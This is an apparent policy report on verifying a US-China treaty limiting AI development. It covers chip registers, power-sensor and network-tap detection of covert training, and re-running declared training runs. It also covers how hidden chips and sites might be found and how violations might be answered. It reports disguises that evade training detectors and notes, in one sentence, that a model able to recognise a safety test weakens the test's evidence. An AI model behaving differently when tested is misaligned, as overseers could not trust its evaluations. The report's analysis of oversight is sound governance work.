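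The threat of a boycott also has to be believable, since a boycott hurts the countries that impose it. The Montreal Protocol's threat was believable because it covered a small range of goods and kept production from moving to outsiders. A climate boycott would have to cover most of the economy, because making almost anything uses energy. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, find that an embargo may stabilise a climate agreement or may be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending on how much countries differ.

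AI chips are more like CFCs in this respect, because they are a narrow class of goods with few producers. Refusing to sell them to outsiders, as the MIRI draft proposes, would put more pressure on most countries than on China, which already has to manage without the best American chips.

### Two powers instead of 190

Free riding is a smaller problem when two countries matter most. Suppose each country gives up 1 by restraining its AI development, and its restraint gives both countries a benefit of 0.6. Each loses 0.4 if it holds back alone and gains 0.2 if both hold back. Each can retaliate directly if the other cheats, so in Barrett's model two countries can always sustain an agreement worth having. For now, other countries have too little AI compute to undo much of the benefit.

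But the model assumes that everyone can see who is cutting, which might not be true of AI. It also assumes that countries care only about their own results. If each government instead counted half of its rival's gain as a loss to itself, the value of mutual restraint would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and the value of racing in secret while the other holds back would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. If each counted all of its rival's gain as a loss, neither would see any value in a deal that benefited both equally.

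Relative advantage matters in climate policy too. One American objection to the Kyoto Protocol was that factories would move to countries without emissions targets. But few people expected a country with higher emissions to become militarily dominant, whereas some American and Chinese officials expect the country with the best AI to do so.

### Gradual harm and sudden harm

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific agreement about the danger, available alternatives and financial help for poorer countries. The first two may be weaker for AI. The paper adds that AI develops faster than the climate problem and has more immediate effects on competition.

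*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientific assessments guide national policies. A similar panel for AI would be useful, but agreement about climate science does not make emissions cuts any cheaper. Barrett records that carbon dioxide emissions rose by 32% between 1988, when the climate panel was founded, and 2004.

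The ozone and climate agreements benefit from good measurements. A tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage wherever a factory releases it, and governments can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel a country burns. Neither training compute nor test results measure the danger of an AI model nearly as reliably.

Because ozone loss and warming are gradual, governments could start with weak limits and tighten them as the evidence improved. This approach might not work for AI. If an AI system caused a catastrophe soon after developers created it, governments might have little warning and no chance to correct a weak treaty afterwards.

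Barrett points out that ozone loss hurts every country, while gradual warming benefits some, which makes climate cooperation harder. A sudden and lasting loss of control over AI would, like ozone loss, benefit no country. In that respect, agreement could be easier to reach on AI than on climate, provided that both governments believe such a loss of control could happen.

### Whether treaties change what countries do

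Countries usually comply with the treaties they join. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes took this as a sign that treaties work without sanctions. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because most treaties require little more than countries would have done anyway.

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and pooled the 82 with good enough data, which covered 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no significant effect overall.

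Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that oversight, transparency and complaint procedures made no measurable difference. If that holds for AI, inspections will do little unless countries that fail them face penalties.

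Trade treaties may work better because the victim of a violation can easily retaliate. In 2003 the European Union prepared tariffs on Florida oranges and other American goods after the United States refused to lift illegal tariffs on steel. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Retaliation would be less attractive under an AI treaty, since a country that responded to cheating by racing to develop AI would also bring back the danger the treaty was meant to reduce.

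These findings do not show that an AI treaty would fail. Studies of this kind often compare members with non-members, which is hard for a treaty like Montreal that every country has joined. Countries also choose which treaties to sign, which makes it hard to separate a treaty's effect from what its members already wanted. The review also excluded treaties between only two countries, such as the Soviet-American arms agreements, which are closer to what the United States and China would negotiate. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier suggests that treaties among fewer than about five countries have more effect, perhaps because their members are more committed or feel more accountable to each other.

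## How could inspectors check what a declared data centre is doing?

Unlike a nuclear weapons programme, a data centre produces no radiation or missile tests to detect, so inspectors would need another way to learn what its chips have been calculating. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of research on the subject lists what they would want to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the models trained on them can do.

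Suppose an American company declares a site with 100,000 H100 chips, slightly larger than Huawei's site at Horinger, and Chinese inspectors have to check it. The treaty requires companies to declare and test every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company reports that for 30 days half its chips trained one model and the other half ran existing models for customers (inference). If the chips spend 40% of their time on useful work, the whole site can do about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, so the declared run used about 5 × 10²⁵. The inspectors want to know whether the company described that run accurately, and whether the other half of the site secretly trained a second model.

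### Counting and sealing the chips

The company first hands over a register with the serial number and location of every chip. Inspectors pick entries at random and look for those chips. As in inspections of nuclear material, about 230 checks would probably reveal if 1% of the chips were missing. Each check proves only that a chip with the listed serial number was in the listed location that day.

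Inspectors can seal the server cases and install cameras to make it likely that the chips stay in the data centre. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper with several authors from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also suggest visits during construction to rule out hidden rooms, and chip identifiers that are hard to copy. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft, Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop a capable state any time soon, and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards would have to watch the site continuously.

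None of this requires new technology. But a complete and sealed set of chips could still be training a forbidden model.

### Reading the power supply

Training repeats a cycle in which the model makes predictions and the program works out how to adjust the weights, then updates them. Inference includes only the predictions. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Inspectors would own the sensor, whereas the chip reports its own power use through software that the operator controls and could use to replay old readings.

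Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training as inference in four ways. Their improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had never seen that disguise. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, until they added a rule that raised the figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

Inspectors cannot foresee every way an operator might disguise its work, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. On one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But inspectors must first record the declared work on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can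 learn to accept training without any sign of a problem.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips or use a less detailed measurement. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter for a whole building. When thousands of chips train one model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training an equally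 good model with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute.

These results are promising but preliminary, because Kimpson and colleagues had no power readings from a real data centre. Other machines with a similar cycle would also set off the detector. The method works best at a site that should not be training anything. At the example site, a whole-building meter would mostly pick up the declared run, so inspectors would need separate meters for the half that is supposed to do inference.

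### Making the totals add up

Inspectors can also check whether the site used more electricity, or took longer, than the declared work required. This makes a large hidden run unlikely but could miss a small one. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the start-up's plan to estimate compute from power readings to within 10%. At the example site, 10% of a month's capacity is 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which companies must declare a run. Even an error of 1% could hide a run at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

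A meter that is good enough for a treaty with a high threshold could be useless for a stricter one. Baker and colleagues think such external devices would best suit a treaty's early years, because smaller amounts of compute will matter as algorithms improve.

A network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable, provides separate evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device turns the data into hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data but do not reveal its contents. Inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they choose some at random, and the company has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If the company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding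 at least one misreported record.

Network taps at the edge of the site are meant to stop the company from sending a secretly trained model out by cable, but they would not stop the training itself. Guards would have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a drive. Taps between the chips could detect the training, but Baker and colleagues warn that the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign networking hardware.

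### Re-running parts of the declared run

Inspectors also need to check the training run that the company declared. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is the starting point for much of the work on this. In Shavit's proposal, software built into the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights. The company keeps enough information to show how it trained the model up to that point, and governments monitor the chip supply so that nobody can gather many chips in secret.

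In the example, the company saves 10,000 snapshots. During the run it sends the inspectors a hash of each snapshot and of the data and code used between snapshots. This commits it to one account of the run without revealing any of it. Afterwards the inspectors choose some of the 10,000 segments at random. A computer they trust loads each chosen segment's first snapshot, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next snapshot. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a similar method for customers of AI companies, explains that matching hashes show that nobody has tampered with the records, and that matching numbers show that the calculation was correct. The numbers will differ slightly because chips round differently, so the treaty would have to set a tolerance.

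Suppose 5% of the segments are false and the inspectors check 60. The chance that they miss every false segment is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. They also have to repeat only 0.6% of the training. This calculation assumes that:

- the company committed to its records before it could know which segments the inspectors would choose;
- the inspectors chose at random;
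- every false segment fails the check and every honest one passes.

If the check recognised only four out of five false segments, the chance of finding one would fall to 91%. If it recognised every false segment but only 1% of the segments were false, the chance would be 45%. If 1% of genuine segments failed because of rounding or faulty equipment, an honest company would have a 45% chance of failing at least one check. The two governments would need to agree on how to repeat and investigate a failed check before either accused the other of cheating.

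Inspectors should always check the beginning of the run, even if it isn't among the randomly chosen segments. If the company started from a model it had already trained in secret, every later segment could be genuine, and 60 random checks would almost certainly miss the false start. The first snapshot should contain the random numbers that training normally starts from.

By re-running segments of a declared run, inspectors can become highly confident that it happened as recorded. They cannot tell from this whether anything else ran at the site, so they also need meters or taps. Baker and colleagues add that a company might be able to fake records of training it never did, and they list better tests for this among the unsolved problems.

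### Whose computers would do the checking?

Baker and colleagues suggest re-running a company's training in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides secure. If China were inspecting an American company, China would supply and operate the computers inside, because its inspectors would not rely on the company's own. The company would not send its weights to Beijing, so the United States would control the building, block radio signals, search people as they left and let out only the agreed results.

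Chinese inspectors who reran an American company's training to check it would presumably want to use Chinese chips, even if the company had trained its model on Nvidia's. The company could convert its code to run on Chinese chips, but the results would probably match the original less closely. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitating one AI chip exactly on other hardware makes the work about 10,000 times more expensive. American inspectors would have the same difficulty with models that Chinese companies trained on Huawei chips.

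Chips that monitored themselves would reduce the need for re-running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of a security system for this purpose. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version with a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure, which manufacturers could build into new hardware or add to existing hardware. Such a system could check what a chip was doing, and some versions would block forbidden work.

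But both countries would have to trust whoever designed and made the hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Existing security features also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in such features from Intel and AMD in 2024 alone. Flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

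Cankaya proposes a design whose security depends on simple devices from different suppliers that check each other's results, and on optical parts that both sides can inspect. This would avoid relying on any chip that both sides have to trust.

### Testing the model, and evaluators who stay

Once the training records pass, the inspectors can test the finished model in the trusted cluster. They first compare its hash with the hash of the last snapshot to check that the company has given them the right model. The cluster then runs the agreed tests and reports whether the model passed.

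The inspectors may need to keep their own tests secret. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that if a company knew the questions, it could train its model to pass them, and that a test about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated a way to run tests that keeps each side's data private.

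A model that passes safety tests is somewhat more likely to be safe, but the result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test. After release, inspectors would also need to check that customers were getting the model that passed. They could use the method in *DiFR* (2025), re-running a sample of the model's answers to see whether any differences were small enough to be rounding errors or large enough to suggest that the company had switched models or changed the settings.

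Outside evaluators working inside a company could notice things that no sensor measures, such as staff ignoring an alarm. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would give evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In late November, he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

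That arrangement would not reassure Beijing much, because Anthropic invited the evaluators and can presumably ask them to leave. A treaty would have to give evaluators the right to stay, and both governments would have to trust the people chosen. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national inspection office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews, and hiring foreign citizens might also work for resident evaluators. Evaluators with this much access would also attract spies. METR reported in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

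### Protecting weights, trade secrets and military work

A frontier model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so nobody can steal the model through a trusted cluster's reports if the cluster may send out only a few hundred characters. Harack adds that both sides can inspect the checking software line by line to make sure it keeps only what it needs, which is impossible with a human inspector's memory. But an unclear result could lead inspectors to ask for more access, so Cankaya wants the two governments to agree in advance on how much more the company would have to disclose at each stage.

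Military work is harder to protect, because even a power reading might show when American forces were unusually busy. Exempting part of each site would be the simplest solution, but exempting 10% of the chips at the example site would allow 10²⁵ FLOP of unsupervised computation in a month.

Limits on network bandwidth might help, because chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas many inference tasks fit on a small group of chips. Cankaya and colleagues mention earlier research on using such limits to distinguish between kinds of work. Inspectors could confirm that the exempt chips had only slow connections without seeing what ran on them. The armed forces could then use AI models in private but could not easily train large ones on those chips, and either government might refuse the limits for that reason.

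### How ready are these methods?

Baker and colleagues considered six approaches: security features in chips, network taps, external sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but warned in 2025 that until researchers made substantial progress, a determined government could probably get around the technical methods.

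The other main assessment, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), covers five families of possible agreements, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work. In an April 2026 article, Harack is slightly more optimistic than Baker and colleagues. He thinks existing technology is good enough to start with commercial models, but perhaps not to protect state secrets from the United States or China. He thinks a more robust system needs "a few years" of work.

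Recent trials have been small. The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot that re-runs work on a rack of H200 chips and uses network taps, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing is equipping two servers with 16 H100s in total, which an independent team will attack during an 18-month project. Lucid has promised to publish the failures too. It says the result will not be good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to expand such a system to 100,000 chips. It also cites Amodo's review of the field, which found good progress on the algorithms but not on physical security or on proving that taps are correctly installed.

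The times in the table are rough estimates that assume governments pay for the work.

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Time and cost | Who must trust whose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register, seals and cameras | Usable now | Months; mainly staff and cameras | Both sides must accept the cameras and seals |
| Power sensors | Trials on single chips, simulations of whole sites | 2–4 years; simple parts, but perhaps one sensor per chip | Inspectors use their own sensors, and the company must be sure they do not spy |
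| Network taps | Designs and a pilot | A few months' work by a small team for a demonstration, 2–4 years for large sites | Each side can check the other's devices |
| Training records and trusted clusters | Pilot on one rack | 2–4 years; extra computers and storage | Inspectors supply the computers, and the company's side controls the building |
| Security features in chips | On sale, but not secure against states | 5–10 years; up to $120 billion to replace 4 million chips | Both sides must trust the designer and manufacturer |
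| Resident evaluators | Working at Anthropic | Months; mainly salaries | Little hardware, but both sides must trust the evaluators |

Cankaya wants the added monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For Huawei's $6.4 billion site at Horinger, those limits would be at most $640 million and $64 million. Research spending has been far smaller. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware guarantees in 2024, and a further $2–10 million announced in 2025 for similar mechanisms.

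With serious funding, inspectors could probably check large declared training runs by the early 2030s. It is less certain that they could enforce a ceiling as low as the MIRI draft's, because small measurement errors at a big site would be enough to hide a training run that exceeds it.

### Why inference and research are harder to check

A large training run is a single job that occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves a continuous record, whereas inference consists of millions of short, unrelated jobs. Inspectors could re-run a sample of these jobs to confirm which model produced each answer. But to decide whether someone had used the model to plan a cyber attack, they would have to read the answers, which would intrude on customers' privacy. Cankaya considers banned uses of permitted models the hardest violation to detect.

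Random sampling also works badly when a single answer can do serious harm. If one answer in ten million helped someone make a weapon, inspectors would have to check about 30 million answers for a 95% chance of finding one.

The line between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and then learns from the attempts that succeeded. Much of the computing is therefore inference, and only some of it updates the weights. The H200 trials recorded simpler kinds of training, so they do not show how well a power sensor would detect this mixture.

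Research experiments can be even smaller. A hundred H100s, a thousandth of the example site's chips, could finish an experiment of 10²² FLOP in about three days. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which would exclude most such experiments. An idea for a better algorithm may need no chips until someone tests it.

Amodei's waiting period would combine both difficulties, because inspectors would have to judge which of a new model's tasks counted as AI research. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work, since their memories could be wiped after they read confidential material. But each government would then have to trust an auditor that its rival might have trained.

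## How could hidden AI development be found?

Inspectors could check every declared data centre and still miss any that a country had not declared. If China declared 1.5 million AI chips and inspectors found them all, it could still have another 100,000 elsewhere. Iraq and the Soviet Union both ran secret weapons programmes beyond the inspectors' reach.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding chips that are already hidden. They reviewed eight sets of proposals and found that most of the attention goes to monitored sites. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less compute. Both work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which promotes its own treaty, so this conclusion goes against their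 interests.

### Counting the chips

In principle, inspectors could calculate the number of hidden chips by subtracting the chips that owners had declared or scrapped from the total that factories had made and sold. But the remainder is much smaller than the total, so a small percentage error in the total could produce a large percentage error in the number of hidden chips.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake about the American company Oracle that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. That mistake was about as large as the untraced stock that might include chips used to violate a treaty. Governments with access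 to the sellers' records should be able to track chips more accurately.

China's total computing power is harder to estimate. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that a Chinese ministry claims 1,882 exaflops, or 1.882 × 10²¹ operations a second. The headline compares this with the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The Top500 is a poor guide because owners choose whether to enter their machines, and it tests more precise arithmetic than AI needs. If the ministry counted the kind of arithmetic AI uses, its figure equals the computing power of about 1.9 million H100 chips.

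Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a similar total. Its median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, on top of roughly 1.2 million that China bought legally or made itself. But its range for smuggling is so wide that the total could be between about 1.5 and 2.8 million, so a hidden stock of 100,000 would not show up.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The first was to add up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjust for false allegations and undiscovered cases. Two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the documented chips. Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling comes to light, so Epoch assumed about a quarter, based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second was to multiply the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each was likely to sell. The methods gave medians of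 about 530,000 and 700,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

Chip sellers' assurances are not much help in finding hidden AI development. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted, according to an opinion piece in CyberScoop. Within three weeks in 2026, prosecutors charged six men with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. One indictment covers servers that reached China in April and May 2025, so the public learned of them most of a year later. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted chips were still getting past the restrictions.

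The Chinese government may know about chips smuggled into China, since selling them there is legal. If it wanted a treaty to work, it could order the chips' owners to declare them. But the United States would have no reliable total to compare with the declared number.

New chips would be easier to track because TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say only three companies make the fast memory these chips need. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. China's existing chip factories are not secret, but the United States would need its own inspectors or cameras there to trust their output figures. It would have to rely largely on Chinese records for chips those factories made before the treaty.

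### What stands out from above

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the largest AI cluster of early 2025 at about 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The table applies that figure to smaller sites. The last column assumes H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Chips | Power | What an observer might notice | Time to train with 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | Very large cooling plant, and as much power as 125,000 American homes use | 3 days |
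| 10,000 | 15 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 9½ months |
| 100 | 150 kW | Almost nothing: the equipment fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

The power a hidden site needs depends on its chips. Huawei's site at Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a hidden site full of Chinese chips would be somewhat easier to spot. Newer, more efficient chips would make a site harder to spot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, which would let the same power supply support roughly ten times as much compute after five years.

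Satellites are the best tool for finding large sites because a country can use them without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, the cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate a Google site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, claims that they also show when a data centre starts running. But Google was not hiding the Nebraska site, and a secret project would not file for permits.

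Koopmanschap and Barten describe Joshua Clymer's test of software that identifies data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. They treat 10 megawatts as equivalent to about 10,000 chips, though at 1.5 kilowatts per chip it would be nearer 6,700. They acknowledge that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

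The result makes sense given how engineers cool buildings. A site with 10,000 chips fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower beside such a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 chips can use ordinary air-cooled chillers instead.

Electricity records are more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. A 2023 estimate, which probably missed some sites in China, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Investigators could work through a list of that length, but they would also have to rule out other heavy users, such as the 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States, which average about 75 megawatts. A site using 100 or 150 kilowatts would not stand out among millions of ordinary businesses. Foreign inspectors would also depend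 on the suspected country for the records, and that country might generate the power off the grid.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to disguise the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips is possible, though one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. Satellites also cannot show what the machines inside are doing, so a treaty would need challenge inspections. A veto like the one in the MIRI draft could block them.

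### Staff, suppliers and payments

People may notice signs of hidden AI development that satellites cannot detect. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the suppliers of data-centre equipment for their records, since a large site needs many specialised parts besides chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes tracing payments for rented chips and new staff, interviewing researchers and rewarding whistleblowers. It models the rewards on those of the American stock-market regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

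A secret project is much more likely to be exposed by an insider if many people know about it. If each person has a 0.5% chance per year of telling a foreign government, and each acts independently, the chance that at least one talks within a year is 92% when 500 people know and 22% when 50 know. These estimates are probably too high for a state project, because the same security service would be watching everyone. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, was large but ran for about 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected.

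AI research also leaves fewer traces than past weapons programmes did. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. Satellite images would not reveal a team working out a better training method on paper.

### How much could stay hidden?

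There is no public record of a government catching another country's secret AI project, so estimates of the chance of detection rest on judgement. For *AI 2040: Plan A*, its July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China develop AI under joint monitoring, AI Futures Project estimated that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence", according to a passage quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments act competently.

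The estimate comes to between 20,000 and 280,000 chips when applied to a total of 20.2 million. AI Futures Project says that it remains substantially uncertain and that many on its team had different intuitions about covert projects. It also requires unambiguous evidence, which may make detection look harder than it is, because a government with strong suspicions could already demand an explanation or a visit.

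A formal model still depends on judgement. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the chance of detecting a secret nuclear programme at 1/(1 + e^(−0.4x)), where x is the searchers' technological advantage over the people hiding it. The 50% chance when neither side has an advantage is an assumption. The paper uses 0.4 to match the International Atomic Energy Agency's aim of detecting about 90% of significant diversions, but the agency set that aim for material at declared plants, not secret ones.

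### Why smaller sites will matter more

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of r each year, a hundredfold reduction takes log 100 / log r years, or about 4.2 years if r is 3 and 2.6 years if r is 6. A training run that needs 10,000 chips for a month today would then need only 100, so a violator could move it from a building with cooling towers to a shipping container.

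In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year (range 1.8 to 5.3), so a hundredfold reduction would take 2.8 to 7.8 years. The estimate covers pretraining up to 2023 and excludes later gains from teaching models to reason. A treaty that restricted research could slow this decline, but people would still know the methods already discovered.

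A treaty could lower its threshold every year to keep up with this, but inspectors would then have to find smaller sites, and many more people would be able to break the rule.

Anyone who wants to cheat can skip most of the training by starting from a strong model whose weights have been openly released, and no treaty can recall the copies. A hundred H100 chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit on further training in about a month. A rule against publishing the weights of future models would help only if governments adopted it before dangerous models were released.

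A cheat could also spread the work over several sites. Long distances slow the exchange of results between chips, but newer methods need less communication. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to make any given threshold harder to enforce. However, splitting up a project creates more chances of discovery, because each site needs premises and people. If each of 100 small sites had a 0.5% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that investigators found at least one would be 39%, and one could lead them to others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that the organisers of a network of tens of thousands of small sites could never be sure that no technician would report it.

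### Large enough to matter, in time to respond

Sceptics conclude that a treaty based on counting chips would work only for a limited time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, accepts this. He writes that once a dangerous model can be trained on a university laboratory's hardware, agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few machines.

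Supporters reply that inspectors do not have to find every chip. By Nitze's standard for missiles, they need only detect a violation large enough to matter, in time to respond. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, in their account of the plan, add that such a project couldn't keep pace with the open ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the largest AI cluster in 2030 would have about 2 million chips if present growth continued. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would have 0.5% as many.

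This reply is convincing only if the treaty lets lawful development continue, because a secret project needs fewer chips to get ahead when everyone else is more strictly limited. Today, 1.5% of the world's chips would be about 300,000. A project with that many would probably fall behind if monitored companies kept building larger models. Under the MIRI draft, those companies would have stopped, and the project could reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two hours.

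Better sensors will narrow the uncertainty, but the two governments will still have to decide how much of it to accept. An essay in War on the Rocks makes this point about the 1963 test-ban talks, in which each side based its number of inspections on political judgement rather than seismology. Those negotiators settled for a partial treaty, and Washington and Beijing could do the same. They have a fair chance of finding projects that need tens of thousands of chips, so they could limit only those and leave smaller projects to their own police and intelligence services. But better algorithms would keep increasing what the smaller projects could do.

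## What could be done about a state that broke the treaty?

Nobody can force the United States or China to keep a treaty. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it depends on the UN Security Council to enforce its judgments. Both countries are permanent members of the Council, so either can veto action against itself. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the ruling and then vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling void.

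An AI treaty would therefore have to make cheating unprofitable, and the other party would have to do most of the work.

### From a private question to a threat

The mildest response is to ask the state for an explanation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission where officials could raise doubts about compliance in private. When the Soviet side complained about shelters covering American missile silos, for example, the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. The MIRI draft gives a state five days to answer, half as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too slow for AI.

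If the accused state's answer is unconvincing, the accuser can publish its evidence. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason great powers would comply, unless they can physically stop each other's AI development. But reputational pressure works slowly. The Soviet Union took six years to admit that its Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty. Publishing evidence can also reveal how spies obtained it.

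The next option is reciprocal suspension, in which the victim stops observing the limit that the other side broke. It could match its response to the violation. If China trained one model at ten times the permitted size, the United States could train one of the same size and keep observing the rest of the treaty. That would remove much of the benefit of cheating without restarting the whole race, and it would do less damage if the accusation turned out to be wrong.

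Economic penalties could follow, starting with limits on AI chips and market access and extending to general sanctions. These would hurt both countries. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%. China replied with tariffs of 125% and restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Both governments cut their tariffs steeply within about five weeks. Broad sanctions are a weak deterrent if each side knows the other can hardly bear them for two months. Narrower sanctions, such as stopping chip deliveries, might last longer.

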